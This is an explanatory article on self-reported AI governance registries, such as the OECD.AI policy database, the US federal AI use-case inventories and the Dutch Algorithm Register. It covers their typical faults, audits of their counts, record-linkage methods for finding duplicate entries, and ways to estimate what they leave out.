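# Unverified self-reported registries in AI governance and how to check them

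## What a self-reported AI registry is and how its entries are made

A self-reported registry is a structured public list in which the listed bodies write their own entries. In AI governance, these reporting bodies are governments, government agencies and companies. They describe their AI policies, the AI systems they use, the models they release or the safety practices they promise to follow. The registry operator runs the registry and publishes the entries. Verification means any check of an entry against something other than the reporting body's word.

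Governments set up such registries to let outsiders see what AI the state uses and what it has decided to do about AI. Registries of systems in use are still fairly rare. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) cites a survey by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. Some part of government used AI in 35 of the 36 countries surveyed. Three had a mandatory repository of AI uses, and ten more had a voluntary one.

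People who rely on these lists mostly treat them as facts. Ministries drafting a national strategy look for foreign examples in the OECD's policy database. Researchers at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, drew on three years of US inventories for *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government*. Journalists report the totals as news, as in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Das and Guha compared 8,368 records covering 72 countries and concluded that a register is not a census. Its contents depend on who has to report, what the form can record and how much of it the staff filled in.

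### Three kinds of registry

Policy databases list laws, strategies and public programmes. The main example is OECD.AI, which has collected national AI policies since 2019 through national contact points, the officials each government appoints to submit them. In February 2023 the OECD put the total at over 800 initiatives. The OECD's *Pilot for the AI Policy Toolkit* gives a total of 2,297 by 2026, from more than 80 jurisdictions. The growth comes partly from new policies and partly from a new platform, the Policy Navigator, and an OECD drive to find and upload missing initiatives.

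Registers of AI systems in use list particular tools in particular offices. The US Federal AI Use Case Inventory is the largest that Das and Guha examined. Each entry is a "use case", meaning one application of AI to some part of an agency's work, so a single product can have several entries. Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026), in *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, counted 710 entries for 2023, 2,133 for 2024 and 3,611 for 2025. The inventory leaves out the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies. It also leaves out a lot of ordinary office software, because agencies report 20 common commercial uses, such as summarising a long report, on a separate form with no entry for each tool. Of 45 agencies, 37 named Microsoft Copilot on that form.

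Companies report on both their promises and their models. The best example of the promises is the code of conduct for developers of advanced AI that came out of the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 countries began in 2023. Under the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, launched in February 2025, companies answer a standard questionnaire about how they follow the code, and the OECD posts the answers. By 19 November 2026 the OECD listed 60 reports, including ones from OpenAI, Microsoft, the Paris transport operator RATP and a Korean preparatory school. Developers also describe their own models in "model cards" on model hubs, the websites where they upload models for others to download. Das and colleagues note from earlier research that writers of such documents complete the sections on limitations and evaluation least often.

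### From the form to the published page

Entry DHS-2556 in the 2025 US inventory describes the Department of Homeland Security's (DHS) AI-Assisted Resume Screening Tool. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, sets the rules for such entries in *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025).

First, someone in the department has to decide that the tool belongs in the inventory. OMB asks agencies to list every use in development, in pilot, in operation or recently retired, excludes most basic and applied research, and tells agencies in doubt to "err on the side of inclusion". Nobody outside the agency checks this decision, and if an office never mentions its tool, the officials who handle later steps have nothing to review.

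OMB's form has 23 fields that an agency may have to fill in for any AI use, on matters such as purpose, vendor, training data and personal information. Another nine, on matters such as testing, monitoring and appeals, apply only to deployed uses that are "high-impact". This roughly means that the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The agency itself decides whether a use is high-impact, and therefore whether it must fill in the nine extra fields.

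DHS then reviews its own entries. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that DHS had listed two AI uses for cybersecurity and that one of them was not AI. The department's review process at the time had no step to confirm that an entry described AI. Since October 2024, an inventory manager in each part of DHS has had to consult people who know the tool, and a department-wide inventory lead reads the submissions for completeness and accuracy. These checks should catch mistakes, but they fall short of verification because DHS is still checking its own claims.

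The agency sent the entry to OMB, which set a deadline of 22 December 2025 and promised to review submissions "in line with" its required data fields. OMB describes no step in which anyone compares an entry with a contract, a privacy notice or the system itself. The agency then removed whatever the law allows it to withhold and posted the rest on its own website by 28 January 2026. Finally, OMB combined the posted files into a single public file on GitHub, a step the government's chief information officer, Greg Barbaccia, described to FedScoop as compiling what agencies had already posted.

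In the final entry, the field on possible harms contained a statement that potential impacts "will be identified during AI Impact Assessment", although the tool was already in use. A check for required fields would pass that answer because the field has text in it. The answer may have been honest, since agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the risk practices in place, but a reader of the file cannot tell.

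An entry can also lose its persistent identifier before publication. This is a code that stays with one item through every release of a registry. OMB requires one but lets agencies delete the identifier column from the public version. Das and colleagues found no identifier column in the 2024 file and 704 entries without an identifier in 2025. They therefore had to use record linkage, which means deciding from titles, descriptions and similar information which entries describe the same item.

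OECD.AI publishes entries before checking them. A contact point's submission appears on the site immediately, and analysts at the OECD and the contact points later review and validate it, with a round of validation by contact points twice a year. Validation by a contact point is still self-reporting. An analyst who compares an entry with the text of the law or strategy verifies at least that the policy exists, but such texts are not always available, since the OECD counts 1,091 documents and 2,297 initiatives. The OECD secretariat does not vet submissions for effectiveness. The new search tool built on the database uses three AI models to judge whether each document is relevant to a policy topic, and analysts settle the doubtful cases. This process does not check whether a government carried the policy out.

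An entry can be marked as updated and still be incomplete. A contact point added the database's entry about itself in July 2025, and an OECD analyst updated it that December. In the version published by the OECD (2025), the field for the initiative's overview reads "To be determined".

Under the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, the secretariat confirms that a company comes from an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links work. The secretariat does not assess the substance of the answers, which the company attests are true to the best of its knowledge. The OECD states on the page where the reports appear that it does not "review, screen, verify, or redact" submissions before publication, so the eligibility and completeness checks may happen afterwards. The OECD may delist a company that gave inaccurate information, but it does not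 name anyone responsible for finding inaccuracies.

### How entries go wrong

Missing entries and false entries probably matter more than padding, blanks, duplicates and drift, but they are harder to notice and get less attention. The examples in the table are invented.

| Fault | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Padding | An entry that raises the count without describing anything within the registry's scope | A ministry lists a rural broadband plan that has nothing to do with AI |
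| Blank | A field that the entry was required to fill and did not | A hospital agency lists a triage tool and skips the required question on training data |
| Duplicate | Two or more entries for the same policy, system or model within one registry | A national AI strategy appears once under its English title and once under its French one |
| Drift | A growing gap between an entry and the thing it describes, or an unexplained change in the entry over time | A chatbot is still a "pilot" two years after every employee got access |
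| Absent entry | Something that belongs in the registry and is not there | A police force runs face-matching software and reports nothing |
| False entry | An entry that was untrue when its author wrote it | A company reports outside testing of every model when no outsider has tested any |

An empty answer is similar to a blank, but the field contains text with no specific information, such as the DHS stock sentence about a future impact assessment. Das and Guha distinguish blank fields from fields that a register doesn't have, because a register with five fields can be complete and still tell the reader very little. Of the registers they compared, only the US inventory has a field for appeals.

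A careful reader can find padding, blanks and duplicates using only the published file. The table *Initiatives by 62 Governments According to the OECD.AI Website*, for example, leaves out blank and double-counted entries. Finding drift requires comparing at least two releases or examining the thing an entry describes. Absent and false entries leave no trace in the file, so finding them requires a second source, which is a record someone else made for another purpose, to compare with the registry. Checkers also usually use a second source to estimate coverage, the share of things that should be in a registry that are in it.

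### Why they go wrong

The names of the faults do not imply wrongdoing. For example, the DHS entry that was not AI counts as padding, but GAO reported nothing to suggest that anyone gained by it. The cause of a fault still matters because it determines which check is worth doing.

Simple staff errors, such as misreading a product description or picking the wrong item from a menu, are the easiest to deal with. A second person who goes through a sample of entries with the people who run the systems will find many of them, and the reporting body has little reason to resist the corrections. Checkers also make mistakes, so someone else repeats a sample of their checks, which is called a back-check.

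Unclear instructions cause many errors at once. NASA reported 18 uses in 2024 and 425 in 2025. Its spokeswoman, Jennifer Dooren, told FedScoop that the agency's use of AI had not changed much, but that it had begun to include research and development uses after changes in the reporting requirements and feedback on its 2024 submission. An auditor checking the 18 entries from 2024 might have found them all accurate. It would have been more useful to give several agencies the same few borderline research projects, compare what each would report, and then rewrite the rule. Instructions can also create blanks. In its 2023 guidance, the OECD told contact points who could not answer a mandatory question to leave it empty and send an email, so some empty fields in its database may come from people following that guidance.

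When staff lack time, they file entries late and with little detail. Biometric Update's *DHS struggles to implement AI strategy amid federal policy shifts* reports that the DHS inspector general found 13 AI uses that the department had documented at least a year after the due date. The delay alone does not show whether staff were busy or an office preferred to keep quiet. If staff were busy, an audit would take more of their time. A shorter form, or one prefilled with vendor and security details from the agency's own files, would help more.

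Some reporting bodies want to look active. Companies that file a Hiroshima report get their name and logo on an OECD page, and a government with forty listed initiatives looks busier than one with ten. Other reporting bodies want to avoid duties. Federal agencies had until April 2026 to bring high-impact uses up to minimum standards or end them, and FedScoop found that several agencies edited their inventories around that time, in some cases removing the high-impact label.

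It is hard to prove motive from a case like that. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that the "principal basis" wording could confuse some officials and give others a loophole. Both groups would write the same entry. Patterns help a bit, since honest mistakes should fall on both sides, while self-interested ones should lean towards less work or more credit. When FedScoop later reviewed changes to the DHS list, it found downgrades and only one upgrade, for an airport security agency's tool called Answer Engine. An honest rereading of a narrow definition could also produce that lopsided result. Where self-interest is plausible, asking the reporting body again is nearly useless, so the check has to come from a second source or a random audit with consequences.

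### ClinicalTrials.gov

Medicine has had a self-reported registry for much longer. ClinicalTrials.gov is a US government database of medical studies, and sponsors or investigators write the entries for their own studies. The National Library of Medicine's *Fact Sheet* explains that Congress first required a registry of trials for serious or life-threatening diseases. In 2007 Congress extended it to more kinds of trial, required summary results for some of them and set penalties for failing to comply. The results section opened to the public in September 2008, and a more detailed federal rule took effect in January 2017, according to *ClinicalTrials.gov Background*. An entry describes who can take part, what treatment they get, how the study is designed and which outcomes the researchers will measure, and the sponsor or investigator is responsible for its accuracy under NIH's *What Study Information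 Should Be Included on a ClinicalTrials.gov Entry?* (2026). ClinicalTrials.gov differs from the AI registries in two ways. First, staff review a new record before accepting it, which has typically taken 2 to 14 days, and the study then receives a unique NCT number, as UW Clinical Trials' *ClinicalTrials.gov FAQs* explains. Second, a regulator enforces the reporting requirements. In October 2026 the Food and Drug Administration sent noncompliance letters to two companies, Duchesnay and Addex, for failing to report trial results, as Russo (2026) reported in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*.

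## Removing padding and duplicates from the count

The total number of entries is the figure people quote most from a registry, and anyone with the published file can check it. Susan Ariel Aaronson, a research professor of international affairs at George Washington University, checked the total for the OECD's database of AI policies with a research assistant, Emily Tyler. Their results are in *Building Trust in AI* (2023), a paper from the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank.

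### Aaronson's review of OECD.AI

On 25 August 2022 the database held 814 initiatives from 61 countries and the European Union. Aaronson compared the entries with what each government had published at home. Some entries were inaccurate or out of date, and some links did not work. For some entries, she found no evidence that the government had done what it described, such as holding a public consultation.

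Thirty entries contained no details, and four repeated another entry from the same country. Aaronson removed these 34, about 4% of the total, which left 780.

The notes to *Initiatives by 62 Governments According to the OECD.AI Website* describe the duplicates. Argentina listed its Artificial Intelligence National Plan twice with the same title and description, and Germany did the same with its Competence Centres for AI Research. Australia listed its AI technology roadmap under two titles with the same description, and a scholarship programme for doctoral students in AI under two titles with different descriptions. A search for identical titles would have found only the Argentine and German pairs.

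The Australian duplicates look like a clerical slip. One set of entries for the two programmes has record numbers 24378 and 24476, and the other has 27166 and 27167. If the OECD numbers records in the order they arrive, someone entered both programmes a second time, one after the other, without noticing the existing entries. A government trying to inflate its count would probably have added more than two entries. Still, the slip affects the ranking. Australia, Germany and Turkey tie at 32 initiatives in Aaronson's cleaned figures, but putting the duplicates back would give Australia 34 and Germany 33.

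Aaronson also noticed two Polish entries with the same name, the Policy for AI Development in Poland, but left both in the count. One gives a publication date of January 2021 and no end date, and the other runs from 2020 to 2030. They could describe a single policy that began in 2020 and was published a month or so later, or two versions of it. The table shows how the total falls as the counting rules get stricter. Aaronson stopped at 780, and the last two rows also subtract entries that she questioned in her text.

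| Rule | Entries left |
|---|---|
| Count everything | 814 |
| Leave out the 30 blank entries | 784 |
| Also leave out one copy of each of the four duplicates | 780 |
| Also leave out Portugal's Simplex, which has no visible link to AI | 779 |
| Also treat the two Polish entries as one policy | 778 |

It makes sense to leave blank entries out of a count of the policies that the database describes. But the policy behind a blank entry may be real, so a registry operator should ask the contact point about the entry before deleting it.

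Aaronson then looked for evaluations, meaning studies of whether a programme had met its objectives. Governments had marked 48 initiatives as evaluated. For 27 of them there was no link to an evaluation. The other 21 links led to:

- eight reports that described a programme without evaluating it
- three error pages
- two government websites with no evaluation on them
- one Japanese document that Aaronson could not translate
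- three documents with no stated method, which she classed as evaluations in progress
- four evaluations

This is the source of the paper's best-known figure, that governments had evaluated 4 of 814 programmes, or 0.49%. The figure overstates what her method could show, because she followed the links that governments supplied and would have missed any evaluation they left out of the database. Her firmer result is that, of 48 claims that a programme had been evaluated, 4 (about 8%) led to an evaluation.

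In its reply to an early draft, the OECD said that most national AI initiatives dated from 2019 and 2020, so it might be too early to evaluate them. Its staff said they encouraged countries to evaluate their own initiatives and to think about what data they would need. They added that contact points may lack complete or current information from all the agencies working on AI, and that only some contact points report everything. Aaronson answered that some of the programmes had started decades earlier, so governments had had plenty of time to evaluate them.

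That answer depends partly on which entries belong in the database. Only one of the four evaluations, a 2020 study of Canada's national AI strategy, covered a programme specifically about AI. The others covered a Canadian genomics organisation, a Danish innovation fund and, in 2011, Norway's data protection authority. If the OECD had kept only programmes created for AI, only one evaluation would have remained, and its argument that it was too early would have been stronger.

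The OECD has since replaced the database with a new version called the Policy Navigator, whose announcement Price (2025) relayed in *Introducing GAIIN* in July 2025. The OECD put its size at over 1,300 initiatives in its own announcement, *Introducing the OECD.AI Policy Navigator*. Each entry now shows when it was last updated, which helps a checker decide which of two similar entries is current. The OECD also planned to add initiatives from a project on the EU's coordinated AI plan, which could create duplicates where a member state had already submitted the same measure.

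The announcement does not mention a search for duplicates or irrelevant entries. Aaronson's 4% describes the 2022 database and can't be assumed to hold for the present one. A new count would be useful because other tools now rely on the entries. The OECD links the output of its policy toolkit for governments to official documents from the Navigator. Oxera (2026), an economics consultancy, built a map of AI policies from a copy retrieved in May 2026 and added missing policies by hand.

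### Deciding what is padding

Aaronson classed only one of the 814 entries as irrelevant. It was Simplex, a Portuguese programme that uses information technology to simplify administrative procedures, and she found no mention of AI in the entry or on the programme's own site. This count may understate padding, because she used the label only for entries that had nothing to do with AI and fitted none of her other types, one of which was "miscellaneous", with 100 entries.

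A stricter reader would question more of the entries. The oldest start date in the database, 1969, belongs to Italy's Cineca Supercomputing Centre. Aaronson points out that the research consortium began that year, but the supercomputing centre probably did not. Belgium listed a nanoelectronics research centre from 1984, Australia listed a scheme from 1991 that funds joint work between researchers and industry, and India listed its national guidelines for gene therapy.

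An entry with an early date may still belong in the count, because governments often adapt old programmes to new purposes, and a supercomputing centre is an obvious place to do AI research. A checker needs a written rule to treat such cases consistently. For a policy database, the rule could sort entries into those created for AI, those where AI is a stated part of something broader, and those whose text and linked documents never mention AI. Simplex falls in the last group. Cineca would probably fall in the second, if its documents mention AI. The operator can then publish a total for each group, so that readers can count only AI strategies or include computing infrastructure as well.

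Two people should apply the rule separately to the same sample of entries before anyone uses it on the whole file. If they often disagree, the rule needs rewriting. Even careful checkers produce slightly different numbers on a second pass. An earlier draft of *A Missed Opportunity to Further Build Trust in AI* (Aaronson, 2022) had 28 evaluation claims with no link and 20 with one, while the final paper has 27 and 21. The totals for blank, duplicate and irrelevant entries did not change.

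The rule also has to cover the registry's entries about itself. The Navigator has entries for itself, *Global AI Initiatives Navigator (GAIIN)* (2025), and for the website that hosts it, *OECD AI Policy Observatory (OECD.AI)*. Both are public initiatives about AI, so they arguably belong, but someone counting what governments do about AI would leave them out.

Reading the entry is not always enough, as with the DHS cybersecurity tool that GAO found was not AI. A title and summary can make ordinary software sound like machine learning, so someone has to ask the staff who run the tool what it does or read its technical documents. GAO's finding concerned only two entries, so it can't be used to estimate the rate of padding across the department, let alone the government. Das and colleagues cite an earlier GAO review that found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of 20 agency inventories, but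 that figure combines several kinds of fault.

A checker can save effort by starting with the easiest checks. A word search finds entries that never mention AI or any related technique, and a person then reads those entries and their links. For the rest, the checker draws a random sample and asks each office one specific question, such as which model the tool uses and what data trained it. An office that listed ordinary software by mistake will usually say so. Deliberate padding is most likely among entries that earn credit, such as items in a country ranking, so for these the checker should ask for a document rather than an assurance.

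### Finding duplicates with record linkage

Two people can read 814 entries and remember most of them, but the 2025 US inventory has 3,611 entries, or about 6.5 million possible pairs. Record linkage narrows these to few enough pairs for one person to read.

Das and colleagues used it to link the same AI uses across yearly releases, and the scored pairs below come from different years. Finding duplicates within one file works the same way except for the step that assigns matches.

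Finding duplicates begins with cleaning the text, so that trivial differences don't hide a match. Das and colleagues put everything in lower case, removed extra spaces and kept only plain letters and digits. They also deleted "AI" and "artificial intelligence" from titles, because so many titles contain them, and kept the original text for the later review. The same cleaning would turn both Australian roadmap titles among Aaronson's duplicates into "technology roadmap" and both scholarship titles into "phd scholarships". Cleaning alone would have caught all four of her pairs.

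The recipe suits an English-language list. On the OECD's database, it would delete accented letters from Polish or Portuguese titles and erase titles in Japanese characters entirely. A checker should compare English titles, or translations, and keep the original-language name as a second title.

The next step is to propose pairs of entries that might match. Das and colleagues compared entries only within the same agency. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had 447 entries in 2025, which make 99,681 possible pairs, few enough for a laptop to handle. Before scoring any pairs, they accepted matches that met strict rules, such as identical cleaned titles where each entry had only one possible partner. These rules produced 1,162 of their 1,332 matches between 2024 and 2025 entries.

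They scored every remaining pair from 0 to 1. The title score combines three measures:

title score = 0.45 × R + 0.35 × J + 0.20 × C

R compares the two titles character by character. J is the number of shared words divided by the number of different words in the two titles together. C is the number of shared words divided by the number of words in the shorter title. They then combined the title with the description and with the bureau, the office within the agency:

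overall score = 0.72 × title + 0.20 × description + 0.08 × bureau

The titles "Taxpayer 90 (Palantir prototype)" and "Taxpayer 90" share two words out of four, so J is 0.50. Both words of the shorter title appear in the longer one, so C is 1. The character comparison, R, is about 0.54. These give a title score of 0.62, which adds about 0.44 to the overall score. The descriptions add nothing, and the similar bureau names add about 0.07, for a total of 0.51.

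Das and colleagues published this pair with two others:

| Titles compared | Overall | Title | Description | Reviewer's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Taxpayer 90 (Palantir prototype)" and "Taxpayer 90" | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.00 | Accept |
| "Climate Change Assessment Tool" and "DHS Asset Assessment Tool" | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.18 | Reject |
| "NIH Grants Virtual Assistant" and "NBS Virtual Assistant" | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.08 | Uncertain |

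No threshold sorts these pairs correctly. A cutoff at 0.50 would accept the Taxpayer 90 pair, which is a true match, and reject the DHS pair, but it would also accept the virtual assistants, which the reviewer could not settle. A cutoff at 0.55 would still accept the virtual assistants and would reject the Taxpayer 90 pair. Two cutoffs with human review between them would also fail, because the uncertain pair has the highest score of the three. Comparing descriptions works no better, since the DHS pair, which the reviewer rejected, has the most similar descriptions.

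The scores go wrong because they measure shared wording. "Assessment tool" and "virtual assistant" could describe dozens of government systems, while "Taxpayer 90" is distinctive, yet the formula gives all these words equal weight. Giving rare words more weight would help with this pair, but it would not settle whether the two virtual assistants are the same chatbot, because the file may not contain the fact needed to tell. Blank fields also distort the scores, because an empty description counts as zero. A renamed tool with a blank description can lose up to 0.20. Two entries with identical titles and no descriptions would still score at least 0.98, the floor Das and colleagues set for exact title matches.

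After scoring the pairs, the next step is to decide which entries to match. An entry may resemble several others, and taking the best-scoring pair first can force poor matches elsewhere. Suppose entry A scores 0.60 with X and 0.58 with Y, while entry B scores 0.59 with X and 0.10 with Y. Pairing A with X leaves B with Y, at a score of only 0.10. Das and colleagues used the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method that finds the set of one-to-one pairs with the highest total score. Here it would pair A with Y and B with X.

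One-to-one pairing makes sense between two yearly lists, where a use normally appears once in each. Within a single file, a tool may have three or four entries, and one-to-one pairing would leave some of them out. The checker should instead keep every pair above the cutoff and group the linked entries. Someone then has to read each whole group, because entry A can resemble entry B, and B can resemble C, even when A and C describe different tools.

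Finally, a person reviews the remaining pairs. In the 2024 to 2025 comparison, the reviewer accepted 170 of 186 pairs and rejected 16, so about 9% of the pairs that had passed every automatic test were wrong. For each pair, the reviewer needs to see the original titles and descriptions side by side, along with fields that the score ignores. In the 2025 US file, these fields include the vendor's name and a contact email address. Writing to that address might have settled the question of the virtual assistants.

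The published procedure still has two weaknesses. The reviewer never saw pairs with an overall score below 0.48, so nobody knows how many true matches they contained, and Das and colleagues acknowledge that heavily renamed uses may have gone unmatched. The paper's first author also reviewed the pairs alone. A checker with a little more time can read a random sample of pairs from just below the cutoff and have a second person check a sample of the decisions. If the second person reverses many of them, the reported number of duplicates is less reliable than it looks.

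### When a repeated entry is legitimate

The Department of Justice's inventory has two entries titled "Thomson Reuters CLEAR", one from the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives and one from the US National Central Bureau. Record linkage would score them as a very likely match, but deleting one would be a mistake, since the two offices may use the product for different purposes, with different data and safeguards. CLEAR should be counted once in a tally of products the department buys and twice in a tally of where staff rely on AI.

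The same applies on a larger scale to Microsoft Copilot. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* counted 102 uses that run on some version of it. Most of these uses are probably not duplicates, but they aren't 102 separate AI systems.

The opposite problem occurs when similar text describes different products. In 2025, the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) listed two lines of medical scanners, the Vivid iq and the Vivid E80/E90/E95, with the same output. Comparing descriptions would flag them as duplicates, but the product names show they are not.

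A workable rule is to treat two entries as duplicates only if they have the same product, office and purpose. If the office or purpose differs, both entries stay, and a shared group number marks them as one product. The operator can then publish counts of entries, uses and products from the same file.

PATTERN, a tool that scores the risk that a person will reoffend, shows why the marking matters. The Department of Justice listed it twice in 2025. The Federal Bureau of Prisons did not classify its use as high-impact, but the Office of Justice Programs did. In 2024 both entries carried the older label for systems that affect people's rights.

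Deleting the second entry as a duplicate would take PATTERN off the high-impact list, and deleting the first would hide the prison service's decision that the label did not apply. Both classifications could be right if the two offices use the scores differently. But the prison service is the office that holds the prisoners, so its decision needs an explanation. A checker should keep both entries, flag the conflict and report it to the department.

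The cleaned file should keep every original row, including duplicates, and add columns for the group number, the decision, the reason, the reviewer and the date. The operator can leave uncertain pairs unresolved if it publishes the total as a range. The lower total counts each uncertain pair as one item, and the upper total counts it as two. In a list of several thousand entries the two totals will usually be close, and readers should be told if they aren't.

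Nothing here deals with the same policy or model appearing in two different registries, which a checker can use to estimate coverage.

### How a headline depends on the count

The White House published its consolidated 2024 inventory on 17 December 2024, with 1,757 entries from 37 agencies (Werner, 2024, *Federal Agencies Double AI Use Cases in 2024*). The 2024 file that Das and colleagues later downloaded had 2,133 entries. Late submissions probably explain much of the difference. When the 2025 total of 3,611 came out, Government Executive reported a 105% increase over the first figure, while FedScoop reported an increase of nearly 70%, which is consistent with the second.

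| 2025 compared with | 2024 entries | 2025 entries | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| First published 2024 total | 1,757 | 3,611 | 105.5% |
| Later 2024 file | 2,133 | 3,611 | 69.3% |
| Later 2024 file, both years without NASA | 2,115 | 3,186 | 50.6% |

The 69% figure is the better of the two published ones because it compares the fullest file for each year. The choice of 2024 total also affects the growth rate for 2024. Starting from 710 entries in 2023, growth was about 150% using the first total and 200% using the later file. Using the first total therefore counts 376 entries of 2024 growth as 2025 growth.

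The 69% growth figure still includes both new uses and new reporting of existing ones. NASA went from 18 entries to 425 because it changed what it reported, and leaving it out lowers growth to about 51%. When FedScoop asked Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings fellow, whether the overall rise came from better reporting or new uses, she answered, "It's probably both and also NASA." NASA's entries also made science the most common category of federal AI use in 2025.

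Another rule change pushes the figure the other way. In 2024, agencies reported common commercial tools as individual entries. OMB called this "impracticable" and moved many of them to the separate form for 2025. The share of agencies reporting that they used commercial AI to summarise long reports rose from 39% to 87%, according to Das and colleagues, though part of that rise probably comes from the new form, where an agency ticks a box once. The 3,611 therefore leaves out some real growth in office AI, so the 51%, like the other two figures, is not a final answer.

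FedScoop and Government Executive both report that HHS has the most entries. It has 447, followed by NASA with 425, the VA with 367, the Department of Energy with 340 and the Department of Justice with 314. Accounts can seem to conflict because other agencies lead on other measures. The VA has the most high-impact uses, with 215 of 445, and NASA stands out for its increase. HHS leads NASA by only 22 entries, so removing a modest number of duplicates or irrelevant entries from the HHS list could reverse the order.

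Press coverage can also mislabel what was counted. Government Executive described the 447 HHS entries as "active" use cases, and *VA inventory report reveals 367 AI systems operating in healthcare, benefits and services* (Oliverio, 2026) describes all 367 VA entries as operating. But FedScoop found that roughly 9% of all entries in the 2025 file described retired uses, and others were still planned or in pilot, so the number of AI systems operating at the VA is probably below 367. A reporter who wants the operating total can filter the file by stage of development and group the entries that share a product.

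## Finding what was never entered

A missing entry is the hardest fault to see because it leaves no trace in the registry. Leaving a system out is also the easiest way to avoid scrutiny, because auditors and reporters nearly always start from the entries. A US agency that lists a high-impact tool has to answer extra questions about it, and outsiders can compare its answers from year to year. If the agency leaves the tool out, it avoids those questions and makes no statement that could turn out to be false.

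To measure coverage, a checker needs a list of everything that should be in the registry, and usually nobody has one. Coverage figures therefore rely on a substitute, and different substitutes can give very different figures.

### US agencies with no inventory

An executive order of December 2020 told US agencies to publish inventories of their AI uses, with the first due by March 2022. That autumn, Lawrence, Cui and Ho checked which agencies had complied, and they reported the results in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (2023). They started from an official directory of 278 executive agencies and removed those the order exempted, such as military and intelligence agencies, which left 220. For each agency, they checked the web address set aside for inventories and the library at AI.gov, and searched the agency's own site and the wider web.

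They found no inventory for 168 of the 220 agencies. Some of those agencies may have had no AI to list, and the rules did not specify whether an agency without AI had to say so. To distinguish them from agencies that used AI but published no inventory, the researchers turned to a report for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work. That report was based on an earlier search for machine learning at 142 agencies.

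| Agencies counted | Total | No published inventory | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agencies that the order seemed to cover | 220 | 168 | 76% |
| Agencies with more than 400 employees | 125 | 78 | 62% |
| Agencies with a known use of AI | 49 | 23 | 47% |

The 47% is the most useful of these figures, because an agency in that group can't easily claim that it had no AI. But the evidence of AI use dated from 2019, so an agency might have stopped using its tool, and the order exempted research and AI built into common commercial products. The figure also counts agencies, so it doesn't measure how many tools a reporting agency left out.

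Lawrence and colleagues found several omissions of that kind. For example, the DHS inventory left out the Traveler Verification Service, a facial recognition system that Customs and Border Protection uses to check people entering and leaving the country. The agency clearly wasn't hiding the system, since it had published six privacy assessments of it and built a public website about it. More likely, whoever compiled the inventory never asked the right office, or the office read the definition of AI narrowly.

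A published inventory may not show why an office is missing from it. The Department of Energy listed 45 uses, all from three offices. A fourth, the fossil energy office, had reported more than 60 AI projects in a 2020 fact sheet. Many of those may have been exempt research, or the office may never have replied. The Department of Housing and Urban Development explicitly stated that it had no relevant uses, but the earlier report had found at least one.

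At least eight agencies published an inventory or an explanation after the researchers released their findings in December 2022. Publicity may have helped, although some of the eight were probably already working on theirs.

The 2022 figures are out of date. Brookings counted 21 reporting agencies in 2023 and 41 in 2025, nine of them reporting for the first time. The 41 include 11 small agencies, while the 2023 count had none. The closest equivalent from 2022 is 17 out of 78, which counts a department and its bureaus as one body. The two lists of bodies don't match exactly, but 41 out of 78 suggests that roughly half now report. The rest may have no AI, or may be ignoring the rule. The inventory also leaves out any AI brought into agencies by the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting team set up in 2025.

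### The Dutch register

For *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), the Netherlands Court of Audit sent 70 government organisations a questionnaire about the AI they were using or had tried in the previous five years. All of them answered, and together they listed 433 systems. Only 5% of these were in the Algorithm Register, the government's public list.

That figure sounds worse than it is. The full Dutch version, Algemene Rekenkamer's *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024), reports that 22 systems were registered and that many of the 433 did not have to be. National policy gave organisations until the end of 2025 to register "impactful" algorithms, and EU law set a separate date for high-risk systems. The 433 also include 167 running experiments and 141 systems that organisations had already dropped. Only 120 were in use, so the register held at most 18% of the AI in use, and only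 if all 22 registered systems were among those 120.

In another respect the 5% may be too generous, because the auditors did not check whether the organisations' answers were correct or complete. One organisation told them that suppliers increasingly build AI into ordinary software, so a buyer could acquire it without knowing. Of the systems in use or on trial, 29% had been bought from outside suppliers.

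But organisations knew about the other 411 systems, which they described to an auditor but had left out of the public register. Some had no duty to publish, some had not yet done so, and some may have preferred not to. The Algemene Rekenkamer noted that organisations have an incentive to rate systems as low-risk, because those systems carry fewer legal duties. Organisations rated 155 of the 287 systems in use or on trial as minimal risk and 30 as high risk, and the auditors did not check the ratings.

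Two months later, the Open State Foundation (2024), a Dutch group that campaigns for open government, estimated an even lower figure, with the register holding 2% of the government's impactful algorithms after two years. The register had 675 entries on 1 January 2025, according to a letter to parliament published by Officiële Bekendmakingen, so the 2% implies a total of up to about 34,000 algorithms. Nobody has counted that many, and the percentage is only as reliable as the guess at the total.

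The register has grown a lot since then. The Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) showed 1,450 descriptions on 5 June 2026, up from 1,034 the previous July, and 513 organisations had joined. It is still behind the government's timetable. The infrastructure and water ministry (Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat) told its divisions to register all their high-risk systems in 2025 but only one impactful algorithm each, leaving the other impactful algorithms until 2026, after the national deadline.

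The dashboard lists all 342 Dutch municipalities and shows whether each one has published entries, has joined without publishing any, or has not joined. Amsterdam has 69 entries, Maastricht has joined but published none, and Amstelveen has not joined. A resident of Maastricht can therefore see that something may be missing, which a plain list of entries would not show. Other registries could copy this feature, though the labels aren't perfect, since Drimmelen is labelled as having published but has no entries.

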